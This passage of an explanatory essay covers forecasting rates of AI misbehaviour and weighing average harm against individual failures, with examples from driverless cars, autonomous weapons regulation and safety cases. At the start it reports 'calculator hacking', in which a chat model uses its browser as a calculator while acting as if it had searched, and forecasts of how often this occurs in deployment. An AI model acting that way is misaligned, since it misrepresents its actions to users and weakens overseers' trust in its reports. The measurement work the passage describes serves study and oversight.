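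The largest forecasting error was for what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their test set-up and the live service, and calculate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

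These results support predicting the total amount of misbehaviour when it is common enough to count and users keep making similar requests. Part of the evidence is that the simulation did not beat the simpler forecast, which means that many rates hardly change from one model to the next. However, rates also drifted while a single model was in service, often by more than they changed between models. Some of that drift may have come from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions.

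The evidence for agents is thinner, because the team checked only its chat forecasts against later counts. An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding agents. When that model could consult the original code and past tool results, another model asked to pick out the real run chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

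Simulations are still likely to miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Oversampling risky conversations could improve those odds, but it wouldn't help if the failure involves a new tool that wasn't available in the old conversations.

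## Whether a good average is enough

The owner of an autonomous system can often forecast the total harm it will do, at least while conditions stay much the same. Some people think a low enough total also settles whether to put the system into service. Written out in full, their argument is:

1. The system causes less harm overall than whatever people would use instead.
2. It will go on doing so.
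3. Overall harm is what matters.
4. People should therefore deploy it.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told reporters in 2016 that if their criticism dissuaded someone from using an autonomous vehicle, they were "killing people". The following year, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they simulated, and in some the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. In the *New York Times* in December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's crash record to a clinical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold.

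### Safer than whom

The average human driver is a lenient standard because the average includes drunk drivers. Suppose they cause 30% of a country's road deaths while driving 1% of its miles. (In the United States, crashes involving a drunk driver account for roughly 30% of road deaths.) Everyone else then causes 70% of the deaths over 99% of the miles, so sober drivers cause about 29% fewer deaths per mile than average. A driverless car that is 10% safer than average would be about 27% more dangerous than a sober driver, and it would save lives only if it replaced enough drunk drivers.

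Total harm also depends on how far people travel. If driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths per mile but are so cheap that people travel 30% further by car, deaths rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. A passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus is probably no safer, because buses cause far fewer deaths per passenger mile than cars.

These objections matter most when the improvement is small. Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below its human benchmark, and a gap that wide would remain even with a stricter comparison and much more driving.

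### The price of waiting

A good safety record may not last, since a software update, a new city or a blackout can change the accident rate. People who support autonomous systems on the grounds that they save lives can accept this and still argue that waiting for certainty would lead to more deaths.

Whether a good average is enough depends partly on what happens after a disaster. Suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of the driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, and human drivers would cause 4,000 deaths over the same miles. Releasing cars that are 10% safer than human drivers saves 400 lives a year, or 2,000 over five years. Now suppose early release has a 20% chance of causing a scandal that leads to a ten-year delay in releasing cars that are 50% safer than human drivers. That delay would lead to 20,000 more deaths, so the expected loss is 4,000 lives, twice what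 early release saves. The expected loss would equal the lives saved if the chance of a scandal were 10%.

One company's disaster doesn't necessarily stop the others, though nobody knows how likely it is to do so. The robotaxi company Cruise shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but its competitor Waymo kept expanding.

### What a total can hide

Koopman rejects the premise that only overall harm matters. He and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that a computer driver should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. A man who runs a red light and kills someone can't defend himself by citing thirty years of safe driving.

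Courts blame drivers to make them careful. Blaming the owner of a fleet that has already reduced deaths can serve the same purpose, rather than only discouraging the owner, because the owner decides which faults to fix. Suppose a fleet prevents 50 deaths a year because it never drives drunk, and causes 10 because it passes stopped school buses. It saves 40 lives on balance, but that shouldn't excuse the company from fixing the fault and saving 50. A regulator can often restrict only the part that goes wrong instead of stopping the whole service, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways and let its city service continue.

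Koopman's other objection is that a falling total can hide a rising risk for some people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 car occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but deaths among pedestrians, who did not choose to ride in the cars, would rise by a third.

Waymo's record doesn't show this pattern. In a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles, the company's researchers found that crashes injuring pedestrians were 92% below the human benchmark, a larger drop than for injury crashes as a whole. But the pedestrian figure is also an average, covering children, wheelchair users and people working in the road. Smaller groups have fewer crashes to count, so at some point a regulator has to decide which groups to check without waiting for the statistics to reveal them.

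### One attack at a time

Under the laws of war, a commander has to judge each attack separately. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. It also forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires, and commanders must call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would break the rules.

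An autonomous weapon makes this judgement harder. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, has warned that when a weapon's effects are difficult to predict and limit, it is hard to comply with the rules that protect civilians. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

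A low average error rate doesn't answer the ICRC's concern. Suppose a drone that targets military vehicles makes 95% of its attacks in open country, where 1% of them hit the wrong thing. The other 5% are near farms, where it mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles and 21% of attacks hit the wrong thing. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%. A commander who knows only that average will underestimate the danger of an attack near a farm about tenfold.

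### Shells and soldiers have error rates too

An artillery officer doesn't know where his next shell will land either. Armies describe a gun's accuracy by its circular error probable, the radius within which half the shells fall. If the errors follow a bell curve and are the same in every direction, the chance that a shell lands within a distance *r* of the aim point is:

1 − 2^(−(*r*/*c*)²)

Here *c* is the circular error probable. If it is 50 metres, half the shells land within 50 metres of the target, about 94% within 100 metres and 99.8% within 150 metres. The officer can check what is within 150 metres of the target and decide whether to fire.

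So the law can't require a commander to predict every individual action, because that would rule out artillery. He needs a forecast for this attack in this place, and a rate from similar attacks can provide one. The drone's makers could in principle publish separate rates for farms and open country.

A shell's errors grow smoothly and come from the same physics everywhere, so the comparison with artillery is weaker than it looks. A drone that classifies what it sees may do well until it encounters a harvester parked under a camouflage net. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told members of Congress in September 2026 that statistical AI can give substantially different outputs after relatively small changes in its inputs, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). An enemy has good reason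 to look for such changes.

Commanders also rely on soldiers they can't fully predict. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines might eventually break the laws of war less often than people, since they feel neither fear nor anger. This is another argument from averages, and it could be right about the rate of violations. But a soldier has legal duties and can be tried for breaking them, whereas the legal duties in using a drone all fall on the people who built it or sent it. If they couldn't foresee what it would do, it is hard to say which of them is to blame.

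### Careful and competent

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets both an overall test and a standard for the driver. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer with these vehicles than without them.

The "careful and competent" standard excludes drunk drivers, who are neither. The phrase resembles the test for careless driving in British criminal law, which courts apply to a driver's conduct on one occasion. In the 2024 Act it describes a level of safety, so it could mean that a car must drive carefully every time or only that its crash rate must match that of careful drivers. Careful drivers' crash rate would be difficult to measure, because crash statistics don't sort drivers by how careful they are.

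The Act also requires that a vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally", and it defines driving legally as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Parliament thus accepted that a vehicle that meets this standard will sometimes break the law. The company behind an authorised vehicle is responsible for how it drives, and the regulator can suspend the authorisation.

### Directive 3000.09

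The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association criticised the directive for not specifying which levels are appropriate. An official quoted by Breaking Defense said that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

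It does require testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator. The area requirement is a limit rather than an average, and it helps the commander foresee the effects of an attack. A commander who knows that a drone will search only four square kilometres for twenty minutes can find out who is in that area.

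The directive doesn't set a number for "sufficient confidence". By the rule of three, 300 test attacks without an error would put the error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Senior officials decide whether that is enough, and they must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures requires a new approval, so an old test record doesn't automatically carry over to a different weapon. Supervised systems with a narrow defensive task, such as shooting down missiles aimed at a base or a crewed ship, don't need the senior review.

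The directive also calls for monitoring to catch changes that require more testing, but this may not happen in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects aren't weapons, and some are at an early stage, but nobody can tell whether a system's average still holds without continuing to measure it.

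The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, requires the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement, and he also named risks to American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and nearly two weeks later Military Times was still citing the 2023 text.

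The Pentagon's plans may make the directive more important. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". An official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

### A developer's judgement

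The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* (2026) reports that on 26 February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused a Pentagon demand to lift restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he thought such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. In a later statement, Anthropic added that using current models in such weapons would endanger American troops and civilians.

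The company published no failure rate with these statements, so they are informed opinion. They probably weren't a sales pitch, since the refusal put government business at risk. They also fit the Princeton tests, in which the best agent completed 80% of its tasks. But they concern general-purpose models and have little bearing on a narrow system such as Phalanx.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They still have not agreed on a definition of these weapons, the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March. But in 2023 the treaty's expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Directive 3000.09 sets similar limits on time and area.

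The group then spent three years working on the elements of a possible agreement. Early in 2026 some participants complained that the draft no longer included previously agreed language on predictability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems outright. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting.

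The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any party can block a decision. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. Some countries rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument. Banner & Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* relays the US proposal and the dispute over wording from news agencies and *Newsweek*.

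The ICRC regretted the outcome and again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For now, each country decides under the existing laws of war whether a weapon is predictable enough.

### Putting the evidence together

A crash rate, a proof and a set of tests each cover only part of what a regulator needs to know. A safety case combines them in one argument. It starts with a claim, such as "these taxis are acceptably safe on these streets", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

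UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. Koopman led the drafting. The standard gives developers long lists of hazards and common mistakes to address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test. Developers must also choose measurements that would reveal, once the product is in use, whether a claim in the safety case is false. If a safety case claims that a car always waits for school buses, one car that drives past a bus disproves the claim, even if nobody is hurt.

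A much simplified case for a small taxi service might rest on five claims. The last column gives an imaginary assessor's probability that each is false:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The cars stay on surveyed streets and stop in heavy rain | Map checks, trials of the rain sensor | 2% |
| The monitor brakes in time for any obstacle the sensors report | A proof, plus brake tests on wet roads | 1% |
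| The sensors report every person early enough (weakest link) | Track tests, simulation, recorded drives | 15% |
| The streets contain no common hazard that the tests missed | Log of a pilot service | 7% |
| Remote staff can cope if many cars call at once | One drill with the whole fleet | 5% |

If the service is safe whenever all five claims are true, the chance that the argument fails is at most the sum of the doubts, or 30%. Halving the doubt about the sensors would lower that limit by 7.5 percentage points, while a flawless proof about the monitor would lower it by only one, so the company should spend its next month on the sensors.

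A weak claim stays visible in such a table even when the average is good, but the percentages are judgements. An assessor who writes 3% beside the sensors instead of 15% gets a much better total without any new evidence.

### Looking for reasons to say yes

Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

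Her concern has a precedent. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The year before, BAE Systems had completed the Nimrod's safety case, the argument that was supposed to test whether it was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, which had made people less careful about the safety case.

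Defenders of safety cases can answer that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that Haddon-Cave could show how bad it was only because BAE Systems had written it down. He recommended improving safety cases, not abolishing them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study how to assure critical systems, want developers to keep in the safety case every reason they can find to doubt a claim, with an answer to each. For the taxi's sensors, one such reason would be the possibility that a person hit by another car is lying in the road with only a raised leg in view.
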